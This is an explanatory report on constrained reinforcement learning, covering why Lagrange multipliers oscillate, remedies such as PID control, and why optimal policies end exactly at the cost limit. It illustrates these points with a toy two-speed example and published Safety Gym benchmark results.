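# Remedies for oscillating Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning, and whether they keep agents off the cost limit

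## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit. Training gradually changes the policy so that episodes earn more reward on average.

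Safe reinforcement learning, also known as constrained reinforcement learning, gives the agent a cost at each step as well as a reward. The cost measures something the designer wants to reduce, such as collisions or time spent in a dangerous area, and the designer sets a limit on how much of it the agent may incur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and language model training as promising uses. In language model training, the reward can favor helpful answers while the cost limit restricts harmful output.

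Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against the alternative of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe act. No formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a cost limit, the designer specifies the requirement directly. Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an agent can stay within the limit on a badly written one and still do harm. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments, as they already do with reward functions.

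### The constrained problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Some definitions discount later steps, so those steps count less in the total. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums in their experiments, so J_C is the average cost per episode.

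The limit applies to the expected cost, which is an average over episodes, so single episodes may exceed it. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25 and satisfies a limit of 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the constraint as "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where a trajectory is the record of one episode.

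A stricter constraint, one of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare, requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) adopts this constraint and calls it much stronger than the one on average cost. The average version is popular largely because expected cost, like expected reward, is a sum over steps, so an algorithm can add the two and treat the result as a single reward.

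### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual way of adding them is the Lagrangian, a single objective with a weight λ ≥ 0 on cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, where r and c are that step's reward and cost. With λ = 2, for example, an action with a cost of 1 must yield more than 2 units of reward to be worthwhile, other things being equal.

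In theory there is a value λ* at which the best policy for the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian, but finding it is laborious. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between reward and cost by training agents at 25 fixed values of λ on eight tasks, ten times each, or 2,000 training runs in all. They found that the right value depends heavily on the task and the cost limit.

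Most algorithms therefore adjust λ during training. The reasoning starts from a game between the policy, which maximizes L, and the multiplier, which minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the limit, a growing λ pushes L down without bound, so only policies within the limit can come out best. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A small downhill step in λ therefore raises λ when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. This is the dual ascent rule:

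λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d))

(Ray and colleagues call the step descent on λ and Spoor and colleagues call it gradient ascent, but the arithmetic is the same.) The maximum with zero keeps λ from turning negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. The step size K_I is named after the integral controller in control engineering, which sums past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that dual ascent has exactly this form. If K_I is 0.01 and the limit is 25, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

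A primal-dual method updates the policy and the multiplier λ in turn. Such methods are prone to oscillation, in which expected cost repeatedly rises above and falls below the limit, because λ depends on accumulated past costs and so lags behind the current policy.

These methods most often build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Its clipped objective discourages large policy changes in a single update. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates how each action affects cost, subtracts λ times that estimate from the objective, and updates λ by dual ascent as it collects new batches.

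A large λ makes the policy's steps large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which shrinks the steps without changing the best policy. The algorithm also has to estimate J_C by averaging over the latest batch. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, so each estimate rested on about 30 episodes.

### The benchmark tasks

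Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two families of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the older one, *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019), to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they train. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a marked area, then a new goal appears elsewhere and the episode continues. In Button it presses a highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target.

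The simplest dangers in the arena are hazards, circles on the floor that do not block the robot but add a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside them. Other tasks have fragile vases, rigid pillars or moving objects called gremlins. Hazards often lie between the robot and its goal, as Stooke and colleagues note, so the direct route earns more reward but also incurs more cost. The simulator draws a new layout at the start of every episode, so the same policy can incur a higher cost in a cluttered arena than in an open one.

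The newer family, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), rebuilt the older suite on a current version of the physics simulator and added robots and tasks. In the added Velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward by moving forward quickly, but its speed also incurs cost. Researchers were still testing new methods on Safety-Gymnasium in 2026, including the one in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

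The customary cost limit is 25 per episode. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this allows an average of 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5% of the episode. Safety Gym defines the costs, but users set the limit themselves. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, and Ji and colleagues kept it for every algorithm in their comparison.

A cost limit of 25 is more demanding on some tasks than on others. Spoor and colleagues measured this by plotting achievable reward against cost and examining the slope. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter limit greatly reduces the achievable reward. They recommend testing at more than one limit per task, for instance 15 and 40 for the Point robot's Goal task and 50 and 150 for its Button task. A ranking of methods at 25 may not hold at other limits.

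### Three questions behind the word "safe"

A paper may call an agent safe on the strength of three quite different measurements.

The size of cost swings during training matters most when the agent learns in the real world, where every unsafe step has consequences. Stooke and colleagues describe a stricter, ideal problem in which every policy during training, not just the last, satisfies J_C ≤ d. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy.

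The choice of measure also affects what a study can detect. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, but admit that it can conceal oscillation. A run whose expected cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the excess over the limit at each update. With a limit of 25, the steady run scores zero, while the alternating run gains 25 at every second update.

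The **margin** of the final policy is the cost limit minus the policy's expected episode cost. An agent with zero margin is exactly at the limit, and one with a negative margin exceeds it. A method can eliminate all oscillation and still produce a policy with zero margin.

Many published figures for "final" cost are averages over the end of training, so they need to be read with some care. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of each run, about 87 rounds of data collection in their set-up, and then over ten runs. If cost is still swinging evenly around the limit, this average will be close to the limit, but the cost of the last iterate, the policy at the end of the run, may be well above or below it. Spoor and colleagues also warn that a method with an acceptable average may still produce individual runs that break the constraint.

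The **episode violation rate** is the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. It is probably the closest of the three to what a layperson means by safe, and the CMDP places almost no restriction on it. Suppose the limit is 25, costs are whole numbers and a policy has a margin of exactly zero, so its average cost is 25. If every episode costs 25, the violation rate is 0%. If 25 out of 26 episodes cost 26 each and the remaining one costs nothing, the violation rate is 96%, which is the maximum because each violating episode costs at least 26. A policy can also break the limit when few of its episodes exceed it. If 99 episodes cost 16 each and one costs 1,000, the average is almost 26, but the violation rate is only 1%.

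Papers sometimes use the same term for more than one of these measurements. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "violation rate" for the proportion of constraint violations during training and, in a separate comparison, for the performance of trained policies. A low violation rate during training is little evidence of how the trained agent will behave.

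All three questions apply to each of five remedies that researchers have proposed for an oscillating multiplier or as a replacement for it:

- PID control makes λ respond to the current cost and its trend as well as to past costs.
- Augmented Lagrangians add a quadratic penalty to the objective.
- CRPO drops the multiplier and switches between improving reward and reducing cost.
- Sauté RL includes the unspent part of the cost budget in the state that the agent observes.
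- Log barriers add a penalty that grows without bound as expected cost approaches the limit.

### A two-speed example

The robot tasks are too complicated to work through by hand, so this report uses a much smaller problem to compare the remedies. An episode has 100 steps. At each step the agent acts either fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow, for no reward or cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) uses a similar two-action problem, in which one action brings both reward and damage and the other ends the episode.

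The policy here is a single number p, the probability of acting fast, and the agent makes a fresh random choice at every step. Write x = 100p for the expected cost of an episode. Because fast steps earn exactly as much as they cost, the expected reward is x as well:

J_R = x, J_C = x, with x between 0 and 100

The cost limit is d = 25, so the constraint is x ≤ 25. The cost of a single episode is the number of fast steps in it, which can be higher or lower than x.

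## Why the multiplier oscillates and why the best policy sits on the limit

As long as λ stays above zero, dual ascent keeps it equal to its starting value plus K_I times the running sum of cost minus the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) interprets the multiplier as a memory of past deficits. After a long stretch below the limit, the sum is low, so when cost climbs past the limit, λ is still too small to stop it. λ then grows until cost returns to the limit, so it is at its peak at that point and pushes cost well below the limit.

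### The two-speed example as an oscillator

In the two-speed example the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 25), and its slope in x is 1 − λ. Suppose the policy follows this slope with a step size of 1 while λ follows dual ascent. Treating training as continuous, and writing a dot for the rate of change per update, gives two equations:

ẋ = 1 − λ

λ̇ = K_I(x − 25)

Cost rises while λ is below 1 and falls while λ is above 1. The only equilibrium is x = 25 and λ = 1. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives ẍ = −K_I(x − 25), which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring.

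With K_I = 0.01 and a start at x = 20 and λ = 1, the solution is x = 25 − 5 cos(0.1t) and λ = 1 − 0.5 sin(0.1t), where t counts updates. One cycle takes 2π/0.1, or about 63 updates:

| Update | Expected cost x | λ | Cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | at its lowest |
| 16 | 25 | 0.5 | rising |
| 31 | 30 | 1.0 | at its highest |
| 47 | 25 | 1.5 | falling |
| 63 | 20 | 1.0 | at its lowest |

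Cost peaks at update 31 and λ at update 47, a quarter of a cycle later. The swings between 20 and 30 never shrink.

Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle offset (a 90-degree phase shift) when they trained the Doggo robot on the Button task with a cost limit of 200. With plain dual ascent, they saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a problem very close to the two-speed example. One action earned reward, the other satisfied a constraint, and the best policy chose the first action 30% of the time. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating around that policy in a 1,000-iteration run.

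The period of the cycle is 2π/√K_I, so quadrupling K_I halves it. On a Doggo Goal task, Stooke and colleagues found that cost oscillations became shorter and smaller as they raised K_I, until they disappeared. But the agent earned less reward at high K_I, apparently because the penalty fluctuated wildly.

Real algorithms take discrete steps, which can make the swings grow. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) discusses one of the simplest games of this type, in which one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it. If both players take gradient steps, they spiral outward at any step size. In the two-speed example, the swings grow by about 37% per cycle if both updates use the previous values of x and λ, but stay about the same size if the policy step uses the newly updated λ.

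The policy also needs time to respond to a new multiplier. In a small test problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed that after about 382,000 rollouts (short runs of the policy), λ crossed the value at which the agent should have changed its behavior. The agent changed only after about 390,000, and λ kept growing in between.

### The damping matrix

The example is a special case of a general result from 1988. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied the same pair of updates for any smooth objective f to minimize and any constraint g = 0. For a CMDP, f is −J_R, g is J_C − d, and x is now the vector of all the policy's parameters. Combining the two updates gives

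ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Platt and Barr compare this to a moving mass with friction. The first term is the acceleration of the parameters. The middle term is friction, and the damping matrix A sets its strength. The last term, K_I g∇g, acts as a spring. Since ∇g is the direction in which cost rises fastest, this term pulls the policy back toward the limit with a force that grows with the violation.

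A has two curvature terms. The first, ∇²f, is positive where successive changes to the policy in the same direction gain less and less reward. The second, λ∇²g, is positive where cost rises more and more steeply, and it has more effect when the multiplier is large.

The proof of convergence tracks the system's energy, ½|ẋ|² + ½K_I g², which combines the parameters' speed with the size of the violation. This energy changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, the rate is negative whenever the parameters move, so the system loses energy until it comes to rest with the constraint satisfied, provided the parameters and the multiplier stay bounded.

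In the two-speed example, reward and cost are both linear in x. Both curvatures are zero, so A is zero and the energy stays at 0.125. Platt and Barr also got undamped oscillation when they used the method with a linear objective to decode noisy signals.

Some curvature in the reward changes this. If the reward is 2x − x²/50 instead of x, its slope is still 1 at x = 25 but falls by 0.04 for each extra unit of x. A is now 0.04, and each swing is only about 28% as large as the swing one cycle earlier. Even with this friction, cost still settles at 25, because the system can rest only where g is zero.

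A designer cannot count on helpful curvature in a neural network. As Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, the Lagrangian of a CMDP is not concave in the policy, so A may be negative in some directions. PID control and augmented Lagrangians both work partly by adding their own damping term.

### Mixture policies and the last iterate

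Over a full cycle, the average cost in the two-speed example is exactly 25. The average reward is also 25, the most that any permitted policy can earn. The training run is perfect by these averages, although half of its policies violate the limit.

Most convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods are about such averages. They apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random to run. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the weakness of these guarantees to error cancellation. The proofs add up signed violations, so a very cautious policy offsets a dangerous one. An algorithm that alternates between the two can have zero total violation and still be unsafe in every second episode. Müller and colleagues therefore count only the amounts above the limit. In the two-speed example, the signed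 total for each cycle is zero, but the amounts above the limit add up to 100 units of cost.

Averaging over training runs can mislead in the same way. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a threshold. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the constraint, and lying on the ground.

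In principle, a designer could deploy the mixture policy and keep its guarantee. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, an earlier 2026 paper by Lu, Lin and colleagues, gives two reasons why practitioners do not. Storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and any policy drawn from the mixture may violate the constraint badly. The second reason is probably more important for small robot controllers, whose networks take little memory. The guarantee holds only on average over many draws, so in the two-speed example, a designer who draws one policy and installs it has a 50% chance of getting one that exceeds the limit.

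Averaging the policies into one would avoid the random draw. This works in the two-speed example, where a policy is a single number, p, that averages 0.25 over a cycle. But according to Moskovitz and colleagues, it fails for neural networks, because averaging networks' parameters does not average their behavior.

So practitioners usually deploy the last iterate, which the standard guarantees do not cover. In the two-speed example, its expected cost is anywhere from 20 to 30, depending on when training stops. Several groups have since proved that the last iterate converges for modified algorithms, most of which add regularization.

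### Why a fixed multiplier does not help

If a changing λ causes the oscillation, an obvious remedy is to find λ* once and hold it there. The two-speed example shows why this can fail. Written in terms of p, its Lagrangian is

L = 100p(1 − λ) + 25λ

For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end unless the line is flat. The best policy always acts fast when λ is below 1, at a cost of 100, and always acts slow when λ is above 1, which gets no reward. At λ = 1 the line is flat and the Lagrangian is 25 for every policy. The constrained optimum, p = 0.25, maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* = 1, but so does every other p, so no fixed λ singles it out.

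A stronger policy optimizer would not help either. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current λ at every update, with K_I still at 0.01. At λ = 0.9, it acts fast for a whole episode, and the cost of 100 raises λ to 1.65. It then acts slow for three updates, each of which lowers λ by 0.25, until λ is back at 0.9. The expected cost repeats the cycle 100, 0, 0, 0, which again averages 25, but no single policy has an expected cost near 25.

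Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate the same limitation with a monitoring task. An agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. But any fixed pair of weights on the two requirements either makes the agent neglect at least one of them or makes all policies equally good. They conclude that, in general, stopping a primal-dual method at some iteration doesn't guarantee a policy that is close to optimal. They instead train a policy that takes λ as an input, and keep updating λ after deployment. The agent then keeps switching between extremes, and its long-run average satisfies the requirements.

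The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason. An ordinary decision problem with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but in a constrained problem every best policy may be random. Fixing λ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so at least one non-random policy is among the maximizers even when no such policy is optimal for the original problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy has no reason to prefer playing at random too.

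The two-speed example is extreme because it has only one trade-off between reward and cost. A robot task has many, some more favorable than others, so a fixed λ can select an intermediate policy. Spoor and colleagues relied on this when they used fixed multipliers to trace how reward varies with cost.

### Complementary slackness

Suppose now that an algorithm overcomes all of these problems and converges to the best permitted policy. Its expected cost follows from a standard result in optimization called complementary slackness:

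λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Here π* is the best permitted policy. At least one of the two factors must be zero, so if λ* is positive, the expected cost of π* is exactly d.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) work out the multiplier's best reply to a fixed policy in the game between the two. If the policy's cost is below the limit d, the best reply is zero. If the cost is above d, the best reply is the largest value allowed. If the cost equals d, every allowed value is a best reply. So if the game settles at a λ* strictly between zero and the largest allowed value, the cost must equal d.

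The multiplier at the optimum, λ*, also measures how much extra reward the agent could earn if the designer raised the limit d slightly. In the two-speed example, raising d from 25 to 26 allows one more fast step on average and yields one more unit of reward, so λ* is 1. A constraint is binding when λ* is positive. If the limit were 120, the agent could act fast at every step for a cost of 100, so λ* would be zero and the agent would stay 20 below the limit without any safety method.

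A method that converges to the optimum of a CMDP with a binding constraint therefore converges to the cost limit. It leaves no margin, because any policy with a positive margin would earn less reward than the best permitted one. Removing the oscillation cannot change this. To end below the limit, a method must either miss the optimum or solve a different problem. Ding and colleagues, for instance, guarantee that the final policy commits no violation only after tightening the constraint.

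### Single episodes at the optimum

In the two-speed example the optimum is p = 0.25. The agent makes 100 independent choices, so the cost of an episode has a binomial distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The probabilities are:

- below 25: about 46%
- exactly 25: about 9%
- above 25: about 45%

So an optimal, perfectly stable policy that satisfies the constraint still has an episode violation rate of about 45%. About 1% of episodes have a cost above 35.

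Oscillation hardly changes the overall share of episodes that exceed the limit, which is about 46% when averaged over a full cycle of the oscillating run. But it makes the last iterate's rate uncertain, because that rate depends on when training stops. If training stops when expected cost is 20, about 9% of the deployed agent's episodes exceed 25, and if it stops at 30, about 84% do. A remedy that only damps the swings rules out the 84% case, but also the safer 9% case.

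The 45% violation rate depends on how episode costs vary in this example, and other policies with zero margin can have rates anywhere from 0% to 96%. An agent that counted its fast steps and stopped at 25 would earn the same reward with no violations, but the agent in the example cannot do this because its policy is a single probability and it keeps no count.

### An allowance or a danger line

Whether a margin of zero is a problem depends on what the limit stands for.

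The limit may be an allowance. Lu and colleagues, in their paper on the augmented Lagrangian method, give the example of a wireless network whose controller maximizes the data rate within an energy budget. Unused energy means users received less data than they could have. The same applies to wear on a robot's parts, one of the costs that Stooke and colleagues mention. On this reading, an agent at the limit is doing what the designer asked, and one that stays far below it is wasting reward. Stooke and colleagues add that a limit may already include a safety margin. If the real danger starts at 40 and the designer has set d at 25, a second margin below 25 would duplicate the first. Dual ascent treats the limit as an allowance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, describes λ as a price that rises when cost is over budget and can fall again once the policy is "safely conservative".

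The limit may also mark a danger that the agent should stay clear of. Müller and colleagues discuss such a case, in which a vehicle or drone must stay within a track. If it hits a wall in one episode, being overly careful in the next does not undo the damage. A 45% violation rate or a policy that complies only on average would be unacceptable here.

Zero margin also makes compliance hard to verify. If an inspector ran the optimal two-speed agent for 30 episodes, the measured average would exceed 25 almost half the time. A small change in the environment after training could also push the true average over the limit.

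The CMDP corresponds to the first reading. A policy with a cost of 25 is fully acceptable, and one with a cost of 15 has no advantage for being further below the limit. A designer who means the limit as a danger line therefore has to add a margin, for example by setting d lower or by constraining something other than the average. In the two-speed example, each unit of margin reduces reward by one unit.

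## PID control of the multiplier

Swings around the limit are unacceptable even where a margin of zero is acceptable. Stooke and colleagues damp them with a PID controller, which adds up terms proportional to three quantities: the current error (expected cost minus the limit), the running sum of past errors (the integral), and the error's rate of change (the derivative). Dual ascent has only the integral term.

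### The update line by line

After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates J_C and takes five steps:

1. Compute the error, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the previous batch, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev).
3. Add the error to the running sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier to λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Improve the policy on the objective (J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).

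With K_P and K_D at zero, this update is dual ascent. Otherwise λ can change much faster. Suppose K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the sum I is 80, and cost rises from 30 to 35 against a limit of 25. Then Δ is 10, ∂ is 5 and I becomes 90, so λ = 2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.4. If cost drops to 20 in the next batch, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are −1, 0.85 and 0, and the clip in step 4 sets λ to zero. Dual ascent with the same sum would have moved λ only from 0.9 to 0.85.

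The clip in step 3 stops a long safe period from delaying the response to a later violation. Without it, 100 updates at a cost of 15 would bring the sum to −1,000, and cost could then stay at 35 for another 100 updates before the integral term turned positive. The clip in step 2 lets the derivative term raise the penalty when cost rises but not lower it when cost falls.

Step 5 divides by 1 + λ to limit the size of policy steps. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which are 23% and 77% at λ = 3.4. Stooke and colleagues also use separate estimators for future reward and future cost. A single estimator of r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed.

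Each of their batches held 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes, so the cost estimates were noisy. They therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and computed the derivative over 15 updates instead of one.

### How the proportional term damps the swings

In continuous time, the proportional term adds K_P ġ to the rate of change of λ, where g is again J_C − d:

λ̇ = K_I g + K_P ġ, with ġ = ∇gᵀẋ

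The policy still follows ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g. Differentiating this gives ẍ = −Aẋ − λ̇∇g, where A is Platt and Barr's damping matrix. Substituting for λ̇ gives

ẍ + (A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + K_I g∇g = 0

The new term, K_P∇g∇gᵀ, is extra friction. It removes energy at the rate K_P ġ², which is positive whenever cost is changing and never negative. It does nothing about policy changes that leave cost the same, so if A is negative in one of those directions, proportional control cannot correct it. (A quadratic penalty on violations adds the same friction term, among others.)

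In the two-speed example A is zero and ∇g is 1, so the equation becomes

ẍ + K_P ẋ + K_I(x − 25) = 0

This is a weight on a spring with friction. The swings disappear once K_P reaches 2√K_I, a value known as critical damping. For K_I = 0.01 that is 0.2. Starting again from x = 20 and λ = 1, the solution is x = 25 − 5(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t), which rises toward 25 and never passes it:

| Update | Cost with dual ascent | Cost with K_P = 0.2 |
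|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 25 | 22.4 |
| 31 | 30 | 24.1 |
| 47 | 25 | 24.7 |
| 63 | 20 | 24.9 |

If the proportional gain K_P is too high, the agent can stay below the cost limit and give up reward that the limit allows. With K_P = 1, cost is still only 22.3 after 63 updates.

Critical damping also fails to prevent overshoot from some starting points. Suppose training starts at a cost of 20 with the sum I at zero. λ stays at zero until cost reaches 25, and by then cost is rising by 1 per update. Cost peaks at 35 under dual ascent, whereas with K_P = 0.2 it peaks at about 28.7 and then settles.

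Stooke and colleagues show that a two-sided derivative term multiplies the acceleration by the identity matrix plus K_D∇g∇gᵀ, which acts as extra mass in the direction that changes cost. The term also adds a force that depends on the curvature of g, which is zero in the two-speed example. The extra mass slows the rise in cost but does not remove energy, so in the example a derivative term alone would not stop an established oscillation. It does reduce the first overshoot. From the same start with I at zero, K_D = 0.5 without a proportional term lowers the peak from 35 to about 33.2.

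### Where the controlled agent comes to rest

When cost stops changing, ∂ is zero and λ can change only through the sum I. The sum stops changing only when Δ is zero, or when the sum itself has fallen to zero because the limit does not bind. If the limit binds, cost therefore settles at exactly d, as it would under dual ascent with enough natural friction. In the two-speed example, I settles at 100, the integral term supplies all of λ* = 1, and the other two terms are zero. The final policy is the same p = 0.25 as before, and about 45% of its episodes exceed the limit.

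Removing the integral term would make matters worse. The proportional term would then have to supply λ = 1 by itself, which at K_P = 0.2 requires a constant error of 5, so cost would settle at 30. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, blamed this steady error for the poor reward of a proportional-only agent on Safety Gym's CarGoal1 task. Ordinary PID was also erratic on that task, so they replaced the running sum of errors with a weighted average of past errors. By their equation, this should bring the steady error back, because the average equals the current error once it has settled, and λ can then stay positive only if cost stays above the limit. Their agent met the limit anyway, perhaps because it also picks the candidate action with the lowest estimated cost. They also ran the final policies of three ordinary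 Lagrangian methods for 100 episodes each, and about half of the episodes exceeded the limit.

Damping can even remove a margin that overshoot had created. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which image networks were trained under a constraint on how many connections they could keep, with the optimum on the boundary. Under dual ascent, the multiplier grew too large and pushed the networks well inside the permitted region. A controller with proportional and integral terms removed this overshoot, which brought the networks back to the boundary. In a separate classification task, the same controller was the only method tested that found the optimal multipliers, although the team had tuned every competitor, including momentum methods, which carry over part of the previous step.

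A PID-controlled agent can stay below the limit only if repeated small rises in cost keep the average of the one-sided derivative term above zero. In the two-speed example with K_D = 2, no proportional term, I = 0 and one full step at a time, cost rises from 20 to 21, which sets λ to 2. Cost then falls back to 20, λ returns to zero, and the cycle repeats. The derivative term alone gives an average λ of 1, which equals λ*, so the sum I stays at zero and cost never reaches the limit of 25. Noise in the cost estimates can have a similar effect when K_D is large.

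### The experiments of 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of up to 200. Ordinary PPO went far over every limit, so all the constraints were binding.

An experiment on DoggoButton1 compared K_P = 0 with K_P = 1 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, keeping K_I at 0.01. Adding the proportional term stopped the cost from oscillating. A second experiment, on DoggoGoal2, varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation became indistinguishable from noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. The usable values of K_I therefore spanned a roughly thousandfold range.

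Each setting's final reward was plotted against its summed violation (the total excess over the limit), averaged over four runs. Proportional control reached combinations of high reward and low summed violation that dual ascent could not reach at any K_I. On all four tasks, it reduced the summed violation when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term was so fast that the proportional term made little difference.

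The DoggoButton1 runs also showed why dual ascent loses reward at high K_I. With K_I at 0.1 and no proportional term, the cost weight λ/(1 + λ) kept jumping between its extremes during the first 500 updates. The policy update ignores reward when the weight is near its upper extreme and ignores cost when it is near the lower one. With K_I at 0.001 and proportional control, the weight was fairly steady, so the agent could learn from reward at every update.

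Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term by raising the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the term, cost climbed to the new limit more slowly and overshot less. They suggest that a slower rise would give human supervisors time to intervene.

These experiments are good evidence that PID control reduces violations during training. However, the summed violation counts only costs above the limit, so it cannot show whether any agent ended with a margin below it. The tests also relied on gains chosen by hand.

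### The return–cost frontier

Spoor and colleagues reported the more demanding test in the March 2026 version of their paper. In addition to the 2,000 runs with fixed multipliers, they trained agents on the same eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three kinds of multiplier at two cost limits each. They did ten runs per combination, for a total of 2,480 runs including those with fixed multipliers.

The first 2,000 runs gave each task's return–cost frontier, the curve of achievable reward (return) against expected cost. Its slope corresponds to λ*, so it also shows how much return is lost for each unit of margin below the cost limit.

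The reward an agent loses by keeping a margin below the cost limit varies a great deal between tasks. On PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward by circling, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and fairly flat beyond it. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On HopperVelocity, where a one-legged body hops forward, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Where the frontier is flat, an agent can stay 10 below the limit and lose almost no reward.

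The second set of runs compared a fixed multiplier, chosen from the frontier data for each limit, with dual ascent and PID. The average costs over the last 5% of training were:

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
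| PointButton1 | 10 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| HopperVelocity | 400 | 428.9 | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 400 | 410.2 | 381.7 | 417.8 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
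| HalfCheetahVelocity | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| AntVelocity | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| AntVelocity | 400 | 506.3 | 323.5 | 376.7 |

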